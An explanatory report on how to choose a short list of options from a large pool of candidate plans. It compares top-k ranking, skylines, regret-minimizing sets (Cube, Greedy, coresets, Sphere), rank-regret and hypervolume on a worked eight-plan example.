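# Choosing which few options to show from a large set of candidate plans

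## The selection problem and an example with eight plans

Shortlist selection is the task of choosing a few options from a large set so that a person can compare them and pick one. It arises wherever options are easier to produce than to judge. A route planner, a search engine or an AI system can return hundreds of plans for one goal, but a person has time to compare only a few. A ranking formula, a filter, a clustering program or another AI model has to remove the rest. The set of generated plans is the *candidate pool*, the plans the person sees are the *shortlist*, and *k* is the number of plans on the shortlist.

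A shortlist may leave out the plan a person would have picked had she read the whole pool. This plan is her *omitted favourite*. She picks another plan instead and cannot easily tell that the one she would have preferred is missing. *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (2016), a paper on database search, says that a user may feel regret, a notion it takes from microeconomics, if she is later shown the best item in the whole database. In ordinary use nobody shows her the omitted favourite, so her satisfaction with her choice is weak evidence that the shortlist was a good one.

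*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes software teams that now face this problem because they send one specification to several coding agents and get back several implementations. Energy planners face it on a larger scale. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) generated 691 designs for the decarbonised energy supply of a large German university campus, in a project with eleven stakeholders from different parts of the institution. People who shop online for a car or a hotel room have the same problem.

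Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, stated the problem for automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a course of action that reaches a goal. They wanted to keep the set of plans small because finding even one plan often took a lot of computation, and a user might be unable to inspect many. They aimed to find the small set most likely to include the plan the user prefers. Coding agents have since made it easy to generate options in at least one field, but people still have to read the results.

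### Plans as points

A program that removes plans by rule usually compares their *recorded scores*. Each plan has one score per criterion, scaled so that higher is better (a low price becomes a high score for savings). With *d* criteria, each plan is a point in *d*-dimensional space, so when there are two criteria, a two-dimensional plot can show the whole pool.

A *utility function* combines a plan's scores into one number that measures how much a particular person values the plan. The person's favourite is the plan with the highest number. The most common kind is *linear*, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Using a linear function means assuming that, for this person, a point gained on one criterion always makes up for a loss of a fixed size on another, however low that other score already is.

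Suppose a program has produced eight plans for the same project and scored each out of ten for savings and for speed. In the table, the two weights add up to 1, so the weight on savings determines the weight on speed.

| Plan | Savings | Speed | Dominated by | Weighted sum (0.6 savings, 0.4 speed) | Favourite when the weight on savings is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | none | 6.4 | above 0.80 |
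| B | 9 | 5 | none | 7.4 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| C | 8 | 6 | none | 7.2 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| D | 5 | 7 | none | 5.8 | never |
| E | 4 | 9 | none | 6.0 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| F | 1 | 10 | none | 4.6 | below 0.25 |
| G | 8 | 5 | B, C | 6.8 | never |
| H | 3 | 8 | E | 5.0 | never |

One plan *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every recorded score and better on at least one. B dominates G because the two are equally fast and B saves more. E dominates H because it is better on both scores. The plans that no other plan dominates, here A to F, form the *skyline*, known in optimization as the Pareto front.

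### Ranking by weights

The traditional way to shorten a list is to rank it and keep the top few. Database engineers call this a *top-k query*. The user states her weights, and the program computes each plan's weighted sum and returns the *k* plans with the highest sums. With weights of 0.6 on savings and 0.4 on speed, and room for three plans, the shortlist is B, C and G.

Showing B, C and G is a poor use of three places. They lie within one point of each other on both criteria, and G is worse than both B and C, so on these scores nobody has a reason to choose it. The method picks such similar plans because it scores each one separately. Plans with similar scores on the criteria get similar sums, so when one ranks high the others tend to as well. The formula doesn't lower G's score when B and C already have places.

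Now suppose that the person who reads this shortlist cares only about speed. Her best choice is C, with a speed of 6, while F, with a speed of 10, stays in the pool. The *regret ratio* measures the size of such a loss:

regret ratio = 1 − (utility of the best plan on the shortlist ÷ utility of the best plan in the pool)

Hers is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Deleting the dominated plans before ranking does not help her, because A, the slowest plan of all, then takes G's place.

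The definition comes from *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases* (Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2010), which illustrates it with a car buyer named Alice. Alice gives fuel economy a weight of 0.2 and horsepower a weight of 0.8. If she sees only a Toyota Prius and a Honda Civic Hybrid, the better one for her is the Prius, with a utility of 117.4. The full database also includes a Nissan Altima Hybrid, which has a utility of 165.4 for her. Her regret ratio is (165.4 − 117.4)/165.4, or about 29%.

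A rule can cause small losses (regret) and still often leave out people's favourite plans (omission). Someone who gives savings a weight of 0.35 likes E best, with a utility of 7.25. If the shortlist is B, C and G, her best option is C, at 6.7, a loss of about 8%. If people's weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that shortlist would omit the favourite of about 63% of them, but roughly half of those people would lose less than a tenth of their utility. The percentage loss also depends on where the scale starts. If every speed score were ten points higher, the same four-point gap between C and F would be a 20% loss.

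Ranking puts a person's favourite plan first if it uses the right weights. If her true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, her favourite is B, and she would need to see only that plan. But Nanongkai and colleagues point out that Alice does not always know what weights she wants to give. Entering them all may also take more effort than she is willing to make. Nguyen and colleagues add that people find it hard to state exact trade-offs but easier to say which of two things matters more. Their example is a business traveller who cares much more about the length of a flight than about its cost.

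In the eight-plan example, even the rough statement that savings matter more than speed leaves only A and B as possible favourites under a linear utility. Converting it into weights of exactly 0.6 and 0.4 produces a list of three that omits A and includes C and G, neither of which can be the person's favourite. The false precision also makes the list fragile, since E takes third place when the weight on savings is slightly below 0.5 and G does when it is slightly above.

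No pair of weights ranks plan D higher than fourth. D lies in the dip between C and E, inside the convex hull, which is the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. Ciaccia and Martinenghi observe in *Relevant, yet Hard to Find* that linear top-k queries often fail to retrieve options that are off the hull or have balanced scores. Yet D is the only acceptable plan in the pool for a person who needs at least 5 for savings and at least 7 for speed. Her utility function includes these minimums, which a weighted sum cannot express.

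### Showing every plan that nothing dominates

Computing the skyline is a way to drop plans without asking for weights. *The Skyline Operator* (Börzsönyi, Kossmann and Stocker, 2001) proposed that databases compute it on request. In its example, a traveller wants a cheap hotel near the beach in Nassau. A $50 hotel 0.8 miles from the sea dominates a $100 hotel 1.0 miles away, so the traveller never needs to see the $100 hotel.

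With two criteria, the program sorts the plans by savings, highest first, and breaks ties by speed. It then goes down the list once and keeps each plan that is faster than every plan above it. In the example, A, B and C stay, with speeds of 1, 5 and 6. G drops out because its speed of 5 is below C's. D and E stay, H drops out because it is no faster than E, and F stays. With three or more criteria, a single pass no longer works, and the program has to compare each plan with more of the others.

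The skyline always contains a plan that suits the person as well as any in the pool, under any utility function in which a higher score never makes a plan worth less. This is because she would value a plan that dominated her favourite at least as much as the favourite itself. Börzsönyi and colleagues add the converse, that every plan on the skyline is the favourite under some function of this kind. This includes D, as the person with the two floors shows. Dominated plans can therefore be removed safely without knowing more about the person, but any further cut could remove somebody's favourite. This guarantee of a suitable plan covers only what the scores record, so deleting G would still remove her favourite if G comes from the one contractor she trusts.

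Ciaccia and Martinenghi write in *Reconciling Skyline and Ranking Queries* that ranking relies on one specific scoring function and usually takes less computation, while the skyline depends neither on a scoring function nor on the scales of the criteria. Because it is so general, the skyline can be long, and in the example it keeps six of the eight plans. Börzsönyi and colleagues measured how fast it grows by generating sets of 100,000 random points and counting those that no other point dominated.

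| How the criteria relate | 2 criteria | 5 criteria | 10 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points good on one tend to be good on the others | 1 | 17 | 378 |
| Independent | 12 | 1,032 | 26,047 |
| Points good on one tend to be bad on the others | 49 | 12,615 | 75,028 |

The bottom row, where the criteria conflict, is the most worrying because conflict makes a choice hard. Börzsönyi and colleagues suspect that hotels belong in this row. With ten conflicting criteria, three quarters of the points remain.

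Pools of plans are much smaller than 100,000, but their skylines can still be large. The expected size of the skyline can be calculated exactly when scores are independent and have no ties. For a pool of 200 plans, it is about 6 with two criteria and about 67 with five. The skyline grows far more with the number of criteria than with the number of plans, so adding criteria to describe plans more faithfully also makes the skyline less useful as a filter.

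A reader who gets 67 plans is not much better off than one who gets 200. In *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, Boehmer and Wittmann (2025) note that the full front is often too large for a person to process and compare, and Nanongkai and colleagues doubt that it gives even the big picture. In energy planning, Bergup and colleagues cite an earlier project whose stakeholders found the large set of generated alternatives difficult to interpret.

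### Seven positions on what a shortlist should achieve

Any shortlist shorter than the skyline can leave out somebody's favourite, so whoever shortens it further needs to decide what the shortlist is for. Boehmer and Wittmann identify three common aims: the chosen plans should differ from one another, represent the plans left out, and score well. They argue that which aim matters most depends on the setting and the decision-maker. Writers on databases, planning, statistics and machine learning have taken seven positions between them.

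1. The shortlist should limit the worst loss, keeping the regret ratio low even for the person whom it serves least well.
2. It should represent the trade-off, so that the reader can see how much of one criterion she must give up to gain on another.
3. The plans on it should differ from one another as much as possible, which rules out a list like B, C and G.
4. A program should sort similar plans into groups and show one member of each.
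5. The shortlist should do best on average across the people who might read it, as *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) argues when it seeks to maximize users' expected happiness.
6. The shortlist should contain the right plan with a probability fixed in advance, and its length should vary as that requires.
7. The system should ask the person some questions before it removes anything, because a few answers can rule out most of the pool.

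## Limiting the worst loss with regret-minimizing sets

The person shortening a list of plans often doesn't know readers' weights or how those weights vary from one reader to the next. Nanongkai and colleagues argue that it is then natural to consider a broad class of possible tastes and choose the *k* plans that do best for the person whom the list serves worst. They ask whether one set of *k* items can make every user at least x% happy. A user is 90% happy when the best item on the list is worth 90% as much to her as the best item in the database.

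An online shop could use a regret-minimizing set to pick products for its home page, as *An experimental survey of regret minimization query and variants* (Xie, Wong and Lall, 2020) suggests. The shop needs no purchase history and doesn't have to ask visitors any questions. The guarantee covers every visitor, including those with rare tastes, whom a list tuned to the typical visitor would serve badly.

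To state the aim exactly, let *P* be the candidate pool, *S* the shortlist and *U* the set of utility functions that people might have. The *maximum regret ratio* of *S* is

max over all *u* in *U* of [ 1 − (highest *u*(*p*) for *p* in *S*) ÷ (highest *u*(*p*) for *p* in *P*) ]

The expression in square brackets is one person's regret ratio, and the outer maximum gives the largest ratio for any person. A *regret-minimizing set* is the shortlist of *k* plans that makes this maximum as small as possible. *U* is nearly always the set of linear functions with no negative weights. A later section covers nonlinear utilities.

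To limit the worst loss, the list needs at least as many plans as there are criteria. Suppose there are five plans, and each scores 10 on a different criterion and 0 on the other four. A list of four leaves one plan out, and a person who cares only about that plan's criterion gets a score of 0 instead of 10.

### The best three of the eight plans

In the eight-plan example, the shortlist of three with the smallest maximum regret ratio is A, C and F, at 6.3%. A person prefers A if her weight on savings is above 5/7, F if it is below 4/11, and C if it lies in between. Losses peak at these two borders, where she values two listed plans equally but an unlisted plan would suit her better. At 5/7, A and C are both worth 7.43 to her and B would be worth 7.86, a loss of 5.5%. At 4/11, C and F are both worth 6.73 and E would be worth 7.18, which gives the maximum loss of 6.3%. The next best set is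 A, B and F, at 7.6%. The list that ranking produced earlier, B, C and G, has a worst loss of 40%.

Showing A, C and F would still omit the favourite of everyone who likes B or E best, which is about 48% of people if weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Showing A, B and F would omit the favourite of only 25%. Someone who minimizes the worst loss still chooses A, C and F to limit the loss of a person at weight 4/11, even though there may be no such person. Supporters of minimizing the average regret, which a later section covers, object to this. Nanongkai and colleagues could reply that computing an average requires knowing how common each taste is, which they assume nobody knows.

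### The Cube algorithm and its guarantee

Nanongkai and colleagues used an algorithm called *Cube* to show that a small worst loss is possible. This wasn't obvious, and they raised the worry that even showing half of a database might leave some user with a loss of 80%.

1. For every criterion except the last, put the plan with the highest score on the shortlist. This fills *d* − 1 places.
2. Divide the range of each of these criteria, from zero to its highest score, into *t* equal intervals. The intervals cut the pool into *t*^(*d*−1) boxes, and *t* is the largest whole number for which the boxes do not outnumber the remaining places.
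3. From each box, add the plan with the highest score on the last criterion.

Suppose Cube must fill three places from the eight plans, with savings as the first criterion and speed as the last. Step 1 picks A, which saves the most. Two places remain, so *t* is 2 and there are two boxes, one for plans with savings up to 5 and one for plans with savings above 5. F is the fastest plan in the lower box and C the fastest in the upper one. Cube therefore returns A, C and F, which is the best possible list here, although Cube does not generally return the best list.

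Nanongkai and colleagues proved that the maximum regret ratio of Cube's shortlist is at most

(*d* − 1) ÷ (⌊(*k* − *d* + 1)^(1/(*d*−1))⌋ + *d* − 1)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and the rounded term is *t*. The proof compares a person's favourite with the plan that Cube took from the same box. On the last criterion Cube's plan is at least as good. On every other criterion it can be worse by at most the width of an interval, a fraction 1/*t* of the highest score on that criterion. Cube also listed the plan that holds each of those highest scores, so the person's best listed plan is worth at least as much to her as the largest of these scores times her weight on it. Added up over *d* − 1 criteria, her loss is at most (*d* − 1)/*t* times what she gets from the list. Dividing the loss by the sum of the loss and what she gets gives the formula. In the example,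 a person loses at most half of what she gets, so at most a third of what she could have had.

The bound does not depend on the size of the pool. With two criteria, a shortlist of ten plans keeps everyone's loss within 10%, whether the pool holds a hundred plans or a million. The number of criteria matters much more. With six criteria and a shortlist of 20, *t* is 1, so the whole pool is a single box and the bound is 5/6, or 83%. Lowering the bound to 20% with six criteria would take a shortlist of 3.2 million plans.

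Measured losses are far lower than the formula gives, because it has to hold for the hardest possible pool and the tested pools were easier. Nanongkai and colleagues ran the Greedy method, described below, on synthetic sets of 10,000 points. With 20 places, the worst loss was at most 16%, including on sets with six conflicting criteria. With ten places, the worst loss on those sets was close to 25%. They also tried four real datasets with ten places, and the best method kept the worst loss under 1% on three of them. On the fourth, which describes the colours of images by nine criteria, Greedy's worst loss was almost 17%.

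Still, for some pools, every short list leaves someone with a loss. Nanongkai and colleagues give an example with two criteria, in which the plans lie along a quarter of a circle and each one is somebody's favourite. Any *k* chosen plans leave gaps, and a person whose favourite lies in the middle of the widest gap loses at least about π²/(32(*k* + 1)²). For ten plans this is a quarter of one per cent, compared with Cube's upper bound of 10%. *Efficient k-Regret Query Algorithm with Restriction-free Bound for any Dimensionality* (Xie, Wong and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to any number of criteria *d*, showing that for some pools no method can make the worst loss shrink faster than *k*^(−2/(*d*−1)). By the explicit bound in Xie and colleagues' survey, there is a pool with six criteria for which any list of 20 has a worst loss of at least 2.9%.

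### Adding the plan whose absence hurts most

*Greedy*, the other method of Nanongkai and colleagues, has no guarantee but gave smaller losses than Cube in most of their tests. It starts with the plan that scores highest on the first criterion, then repeatedly adds the plan whose absence could reduce someone's utility by the largest share.

Finding that plan means searching through infinitely many sets of weights, which a *linear program* can do exactly. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves it quickly. For a candidate plan *p*, the program looks for a list of weights *v* and a number *x*:

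maximize *x*, subject to *v*·(*p* − *s*) ≥ *x* for every plan *s* already on the shortlist, *v*·*p* = 1, and no weight below zero

Here *v*·*p* is the weighted sum of *p*'s scores. Setting it to 1 makes *x* a fraction of that sum, so the solution is the largest regret ratio that leaving out *p* could cause. The algorithm solves this problem for each remaining plan and adds the plan with the largest solution.

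On the eight plans, Greedy starts with A. It then adds F, because a person who cares only about speed would lose 90% with A alone. B and C tie for the third place, because a person with equal weights values either of them at 7 but A and F at 5.5 each, and so would lose 21% with only A and F. If Greedy picks C, it finds the best list of three. It then adds E, which gives A, C, E and F, with a worst loss of 5.5%. The best list of four is A, B, E and F, with a worst loss of 1.6%. Greedy misses it because it never removes a plan, and C is in the best list of three but not in the best list of four.

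For many other objectives, a general theorem guarantees that greedy methods reach at least 63% of the best possible value. The theorem requires a *submodular objective*, in which an item adds no more value to a set than to any subset of that set. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Processing of k-regret Minimization Queries with Theoretical Guarantees*, showed that the worst-case objective fails this condition. Their counterexample has two plans, with scores (0, 1) and (1, 0), and two people who each care about a different criterion. Either plan alone leaves one person with nothing, so the worst-off person's happiness stays at zero. Adding the other plan raises it to 100%, so the second plan contributes more than the first. Zheng and colleagues then used measures of how far the objective departs from submodularity to derive what they describe as the first rigorous approximation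 guarantee for Greedy. They also proposed a faster version that uses sampling to reduce the number of evaluations.

### Hardness, and methods for large pools

With two criteria, the algorithm in *Computing optimal k-regret minimizing sets with top-k depth contours* (Chester, Thomo and colleagues, 2012) finds the best shortlist in time that grows with the square of the pool's size. With three or more criteria, the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method always finds the best answer in reasonable time on large inputs, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

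Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for k-Regret Minimizing Sets*, proved that the problem is NP-hard with three criteria for a version in which each person needs only one of her top two plans. They treat the corners of a three-dimensional solid as plans. With the solid suitably placed, the two ends of every edge are somebody's top two plans, so the shortlist must contain at least one end of every edge. Finding the fewest corners that touch every edge was already known to be NP-complete. They left open the three-criteria case of the ordinary version, which measures loss against each person's single favourite. Cao, Li and colleagues (2017) claimed a complete account of the problem's complexity, and the survey credits both groups with settling the question.

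This hardness matters less for plans than for databases. The earlier pool of 200 has about 67 skyline plans, which give 9.7 million possible shortlists of five, and a computer can check them all against a large sample of weights. Checking every shortlist isn't feasible with 100,000 items, and Agarwal and colleagues offer two approximate methods for pools of that size.

The method that Agarwal and colleagues found fastest uses a *coreset*, a small subset that preserves some property of the whole. Here the property is the width of the cloud of points in each direction, measured as the distance between two parallel walls that just enclose it. They prove that if a subset is at least 95% as wide as the full cloud in every direction, its maximum regret ratio is at most 5%. With six criteria, halving the permitted loss requires a coreset about 6 times as large, whereas Cube's formula requires a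 set about 32 times as large. In practice, their program draws random sets of weights in stages and keeps adding plans until the worst loss is below the target.

Their other method turns the task into a *hitting-set* problem. The program fixes a tolerance and a set of weightings spread over the whole range. For each weighting, it lists the plans whose value is within the tolerance of the best, then looks for a small set of plans that includes at least one from every list. In the eight-plan example, a tolerance of 5% and savings weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give the lists {F}, {E, F}, {B, C}, {A, B} and {A}. The smallest solutions are {A, B, F} and {A, C, F}. Both have worst losses above 5%, because the program checked only five weightings and the losses peak between them. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by guaranteeing a loss of at most twice the tolerance, provided that the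 weightings are close enough together.

For a user with exactly *k* places, the hitting-set method can return too many plans, and the coreset's guarantee can exceed 100% in ordinary settings, which makes it meaningless. Xie and colleagues introduced *Sphere* in 2018 to avoid both problems. It combines the geometry of coresets with a faster greedy step, never returns more than *k* plans, and always has a bound below 100%. As *k* grows, that bound shrinks at the fastest rate possible for the awkward pools.

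### What the comparisons found

In the same 2018 paper, Xie and colleagues rated the existing methods alongside their own.

| Method | Speed | Quality of the shortlist | Bound always below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | fast | low | yes |
| Greedy | medium | medium | no |
| Coreset | medium | medium | no |
| Hitting set | slow | high | no |
| Sphere | fast | high | yes |

Xie and colleagues, who invented Sphere, drew up this table. It conflicts with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that their hitting-set method was faster than Greedy, 7 times faster on synthetic data with conflicting criteria and 480 times faster on points spread over a sphere. The two groups set different tasks, as Agarwal and colleagues fixed the permitted loss and looked for a small list. When the length of the list is fixed instead, the hitting-set method has to find the right tolerance by trial, which Xie and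 colleagues note can take a long time if the achievable loss is small. In the 2020 survey, they ran 12 methods on datasets of up to five million items and concluded that no algorithm beats the others in every respect. Cube was fast but left large losses, while the hitting-set method took longer but found good lists.

Agarwal and colleagues provide the most useful measurement for judging whether lists omit people's favourites. They sampled many weightings at random and recorded the loss for each, not just the worst loss. On all three of their real datasets, the loss was zero for 95% of the weightings, whichever algorithm had made the list. If the loss is measured against the person's favourite, zero means that the list contained it or something she valued equally.

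A person with hard choices should expect a worse result than this figure, for two reasons. First, the real datasets had short skylines (in one, 200 basketball players out of 21,961), so a few items could satisfy nearly everyone. On the synthetic sphere, where all 15,000 points were on the skyline, the algorithms did leave losses. Second, the weightings were random, and a reader's actual weights may cluster in the 5% of cases where the list falls short.

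### Units, zero points and worthless entries

Regret-minimizing sets are *scale invariant*, meaning that multiplying all the scores on one criterion by the same positive number leaves the maximum regret ratio unchanged. For example, it doesn't matter whether a car database records miles per gallon or kilometres per litre. For any weight on miles per gallon, there is a proportional weight on kilometres per litre that ranks the cars identically, and the maximum is taken over all possible weights.

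Regret-minimizing sets are also *stable*. Nanongkai and colleagues call a plan a junk point if every linear utility function rates some other plan at least as highly. Adding or removing such a plan doesn't change the best value in the pool for anybody, so every regret ratio stays the same. This matters when sellers supply the entries. Another method picks the *k* items that together dominate the most others. A car dealer can manipulate it by adding many cars slightly worse than the one he wants to sell, because his car then dominates all of them. In Nanongkai and colleagues' tests, this method did about as well as Greedy on most datasets, so its worst losses would not have revealed the weakness.

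Although the measure is stable, a particular algorithm may not be. Suppose a seller adds a ninth plan to the pool of eight, scoring 6 for savings and 7.4 for speed. No weighted sum of the two scores ranks it first. But Cube picks the fastest plan in the upper box, so the new plan replaces C, and the worst loss rises from 6.3% to 12.4%.

Adding a constant to the scores, by contrast, does change the regret ratio, as the gap between C and F showed earlier. Xiao (2021), in *Rank-Regret Minimization*, points out that this lack of *shift invariance* makes the results inconsistent. If every speed score in the example rises by 20 points, each person still ranks the plans in the same order, but the best list of three changes from A, C and F to A, B and F. Prices and distances have a natural zero, but when a reviewer or a model assigns scores on its own scale, the shortlist depends on an arbitrary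 choice of zero.

A common remedy is to rescale each criterion so that the lowest score in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The zero is then no longer arbitrary, but it depends on the lowest score in the pool, which weakens the protection against manipulation. Suppose the raw speeds in the example run from 21 to 30. After rescaling, the best list is A, C and F. If somebody then adds a useless plan with the lowest savings and a speed of 0, the rescaled speeds of all the other plans except the fastest rise, and the best list becomes A, B and F.

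### Settling for one of the top few, and other variants

A user may not need her favourite. Chester and colleagues give the example of a traveller whose ideal hotel is fully booked, and conclude that it makes sense to measure the loss against the second-best or tenth-best item in the pool. They call this *k*-regret. Because *k* is already the length of the shortlist here, this report calls it regret against the *m*-th best plan.

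The change can make the list much shorter. In the eight-plan example, a list needs five plans (A, B, C, E and F) to include the favourite of every person with a linear utility, but only B and E to include at least one of each person's top two. On the image-colour data, Agarwal and colleagues found that, for the same permitted loss, lists measured against the best item were up to 3.5 times as long as those measured against the tenth best. The lists are shorter because they can omit people's favourites. If weights were spread evenly, a list of B and E would omit the favourite of just over half of all people, yet the measured loss for each of them would be zero.

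*Rank-regret* measures loss by a plan's position in the person's own ranking instead of by its utility. The task is to find the smallest set that includes at least one of the top *m* plans under every possible weighting. Xiao argues that users understand rank but may misjudge the size of a regret ratio, which is often a made-up number. The two measures can give very different results. If 200 plans are worth between 7.0 and 7.5 to someone, her last choice has a regret ratio under 7%, which sounds harmless, but it is 199 places below her first. She might reasonably not mind if many of the plans really are nearly as good as one another, but she would if the scores were compressed because a rater used only part of the scale.

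Adding a constant to a criterion does not change the plans' ranks, so using rank avoids the inconsistency Xiao complained about. But ranks are less stable when plans are added. A seller can add a dozen copies of his product, each slightly worse than the original, and fill the top dozen places for everyone who likes that product best. A rule that must include one of everyone's top ten then has to show the product or one of its copies. Measuring regret against the tenth-best plan allows the same manipulation.

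Another extension drops the assumption that more is always better. Some hotel guests want to be near the nightlife and others far from it, so the weight on distance may be positive for one person and negative for another. *GRMR* (2020) generalizes regret-minimizing sets to allow both. Deleting dominated plans is no longer safe, because a plan that is lower on every score may suit someone who wants less of one of them. Greedy and its variants no longer work, because they require nonnegative weights. The hitting-set and coreset methods still apply but are slow or give poorer lists. The problem is again NP-hard for three or more criteria, and an exact method exists for two.

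Pools also change while people are using them, as rooms sell out and new plans arrive. The method in *Continuous k-Regret Minimization Queries* updates the shortlist after each insertion or deletion without recomputing it from the whole database, and its guarantee is of the same order as that of the best method for a fixed pool.

### When there are more criteria than places

All of these guarantees weaken as the number of criteria grows. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier studies typically used between 2 and 10 criteria, while a house or a financial product may have hundreds of recorded attributes. A Sphere shortlist must contain at least as many options as there are criteria, so for one of their datasets, which describes basketball players by 104 attributes, it would need at least 104 players. Sphere's running time also rises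 steeply with the number of criteria.

Liao and colleagues respond by assuming that each person cares about at most five attributes, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm, AttributeSubset, uses this assumption to return a single compact list, and it runs more than ten times as fast as earlier one-shot methods when there are many criteria. They also built an interactive system, examined in a later section, that finds the relevant attributes by asking the person to compare items. The bound from Nanongkai and colleagues holds for every set of non-negative weights, however many criteria a person cares about, whereas the assumption of Liao and colleagues excludes someone who weighs twelve attributes of a house.

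## Representing the trade-off with skylines and hypervolume

A regret-minimizing set limits the regret of everyone whose utility function belongs to a given class, usually the linear functions. In *On Representing Skylines by Distance*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2009) consider a tourist choosing a beach hotel who isn't sure whether her utility function is linear, quadratic or something else. She can still look at some hotels and judge whether a shorter walk to the beach is worth the extra money. Tao and colleagues conclude that the shortlist should summarize the skyline, so that she can see which trade-offs are available and work out her preference from them.

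*A Procedure to Find Discrete Representations of the Efficient Set* warns that a person's favourite plan from the summary is sure to be acceptable only if the summary is of acceptable quality.

Tao and colleagues also address the case where a person's favourite plan is missing from the list. She can pick a listed plan she likes and ask for the skyline plans similar to it. Her favourite may then appear, as long as the software keeps the pool and offers this step.

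### Counting the plans that a shortlist beats

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2007), in *Selecting Stars*, choose the *k* skyline plans that together dominate the most other plans, counting each dominated plan once. They illustrate the rule with seven hotels near a beach. For a list of one, the rule picks a $195 hotel 1 km from the sea, because it dominates three others. For a list of two, it adds a $110 hotel 3 km away, which dominates a fourth. The advantage is that no other list of the same length could include an outright better alternative to more of the rejected hotels.

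In the eight-plan example, only G and H are dominated. Only E dominates H, while B and C each dominate G. Any list that contains E and either B or C therefore dominates both, which is the highest possible count, and the third place can go to any other skyline plan. Seven lists of three tie, with maximum regret ratios between 10% and 20%. If the program that generated the plans had already deleted the dominated ones, every list would tie at zero.

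Tao and colleagues object that such a list can misrepresent the trade-off. They construct a pool in which *k* skyline plans lie close together in one corner, each dominating one plan of its own, while a single skyline plan in the opposite corner dominates nothing. Lin's rule selects the *k* clustered plans, so the remaining skyline plan is almost as far from the list as two plans can be. Such a pool exists for every *k*, so a longer list doesn't rule out the problem. They grant that Lin and colleagues designed the rule for other purposes, and that the flaw matters only to someone who wants a summary of the trade-offs.

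### Keeping every skyline plan close to a listed one

Tao and colleagues instead choose the *k* skyline plans with the smallest *covering radius*, which is the greatest distance from any skyline plan to the nearest listed one. In the example, three lists tie for the smallest radius, 3.16. If the list is A, B, E or A, C, E, the worst-represented plan is F, which is 3 points from E on savings and 1 on speed. If the list is A, C, F, the worst-represented plans are D, which is 3.16 from C, and E, which is 3.16 from F.

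Representatives can be chosen to minimise the greatest distance from any plan to its nearest representative. Minimising the sum of these distances instead would favour crowded regions. If a planner generates fifty variants of one idea, placing a second representative among them shortens fifty distances a little, and the total reduction can exceed what would be gained by representing one distant, unusual plan. The greatest distance doesn't depend on how many plans crowd together.

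With two criteria scored from 0 to 1, *k* plans are always enough to bring the radius below 2/*k*. Straight lines joining neighbouring skyline plans, starting at the plan that saves the most, form a path along which savings only fall and speed only rises. Each changes by at most 1, so the path is shorter than 2. The list starts with the first plan on the path, and each later entry is the first plan at least 2/*k* farther along than the last one listed. This gives at most *k* plans, and every skyline plan is less than 2/*k* from a listed one. Ten plans therefore bring the radius below a fifth of the scale. For *d* criteria, Tao and colleagues prove that the radius shrinks at least as fast as *k*^(−1/(*d*−1)). By that formula, halving the radius with six criteria takes 32 times as many plans, as with Cube.

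A small covering radius also limits regret. If a person's utility is linear and her weights add up to 1, she cannot lose more points than the covering radius, because two plans never differ on any single score by more than the distance between them. In the example, the radius of 3.16 allows a loss of about three points, but the worst actual loss is one point with A, B and E or with A, C and E, and under half a point with A, C and F.

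If weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the list A, C and F omits the favourite of 48% of people. Suppose each person picks her best listed plan, then takes a second look at all the skyline plans it represents. C represents B and D, and F represents E. Most people whose favourite is B or E then see it, and the share who never see their favourite falls to 15%. Those who still miss it have a favourite close to the border between two groups. For example, a person with a weight of 0.75 on savings picks A from the list, but her favourite, B, is in C's group.

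With two criteria, the best list is easy to compute. Once they have the skyline, Tao and colleagues compute the list in time proportional to *kh*, where *h* is the number of plans on the skyline. Cabello (2020), in *Faster Distance-Based Representative Skyline and k-Center Along Pareto Front in the Plane*, starts from the raw pool of *n* plans and needs time proportional to *n* log *h*. With three or more criteria, the problem is NP-hard. A greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the worst-represented plan keeps the radius to at most twice the best possible. Starting from A, it finds A, C and F, but starting from D, it finds A, D and F, with a radius of 4.12.

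Tao and colleagues compared the two representative skylines on Island, a synthetic set of 63,383 points whose skyline has 467 points in four areas. Their own lists included a point from every area when *k* was at least 4. Lin's rule left two areas empty even at *k* = 10, because dense clusters of dominated points led it to pick only from the other two. Finding Lin's best list took more than 290 seconds, while the faster of Tao's exact algorithms took about 0.6 seconds. Tao and colleagues designed Island with such clusters, so the test shows that Lin's rule can summarize a skyline badly but not how often it does.

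### The hypervolume that a shortlist covers

*Hypervolume* measures a shortlist by the size of the region that its plans dominate, bounded by a *reference point* that is worse than every plan. With two criteria, the reference point and each listed plan are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three criteria it is a volume, and the definition extends to any number of criteria.

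Each point in the area represents a pair of minimum requirements, such as savings of at least 4 and speed of at least 6, that at least one listed plan meets. If the reference point is (0, 0), the whole skyline covers 68 units. B, C and E cover 65 of them, more than any other three plans, so they meet nearly all the pairs of requirements that the pool can meet. The remaining three units are corners that only A, D and F reach. One of these corners contains the requirements of the person introduced earlier, savings of at least 5 and speed of at least 7, which only D meets.

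*Hypervolume subset selection* is the task of finding the *k* plans that together cover the most hypervolume. In the example, the chosen set leaves out both extremes, A and F. A person who cares only about savings gets 9 from B instead of 10 from A, and a person who cares only about speed gets 9 from E instead of 10 from F. The maximum regret ratio is therefore 10%. Choosing A, C and F lowers it to 6.3% but covers only 54 units.

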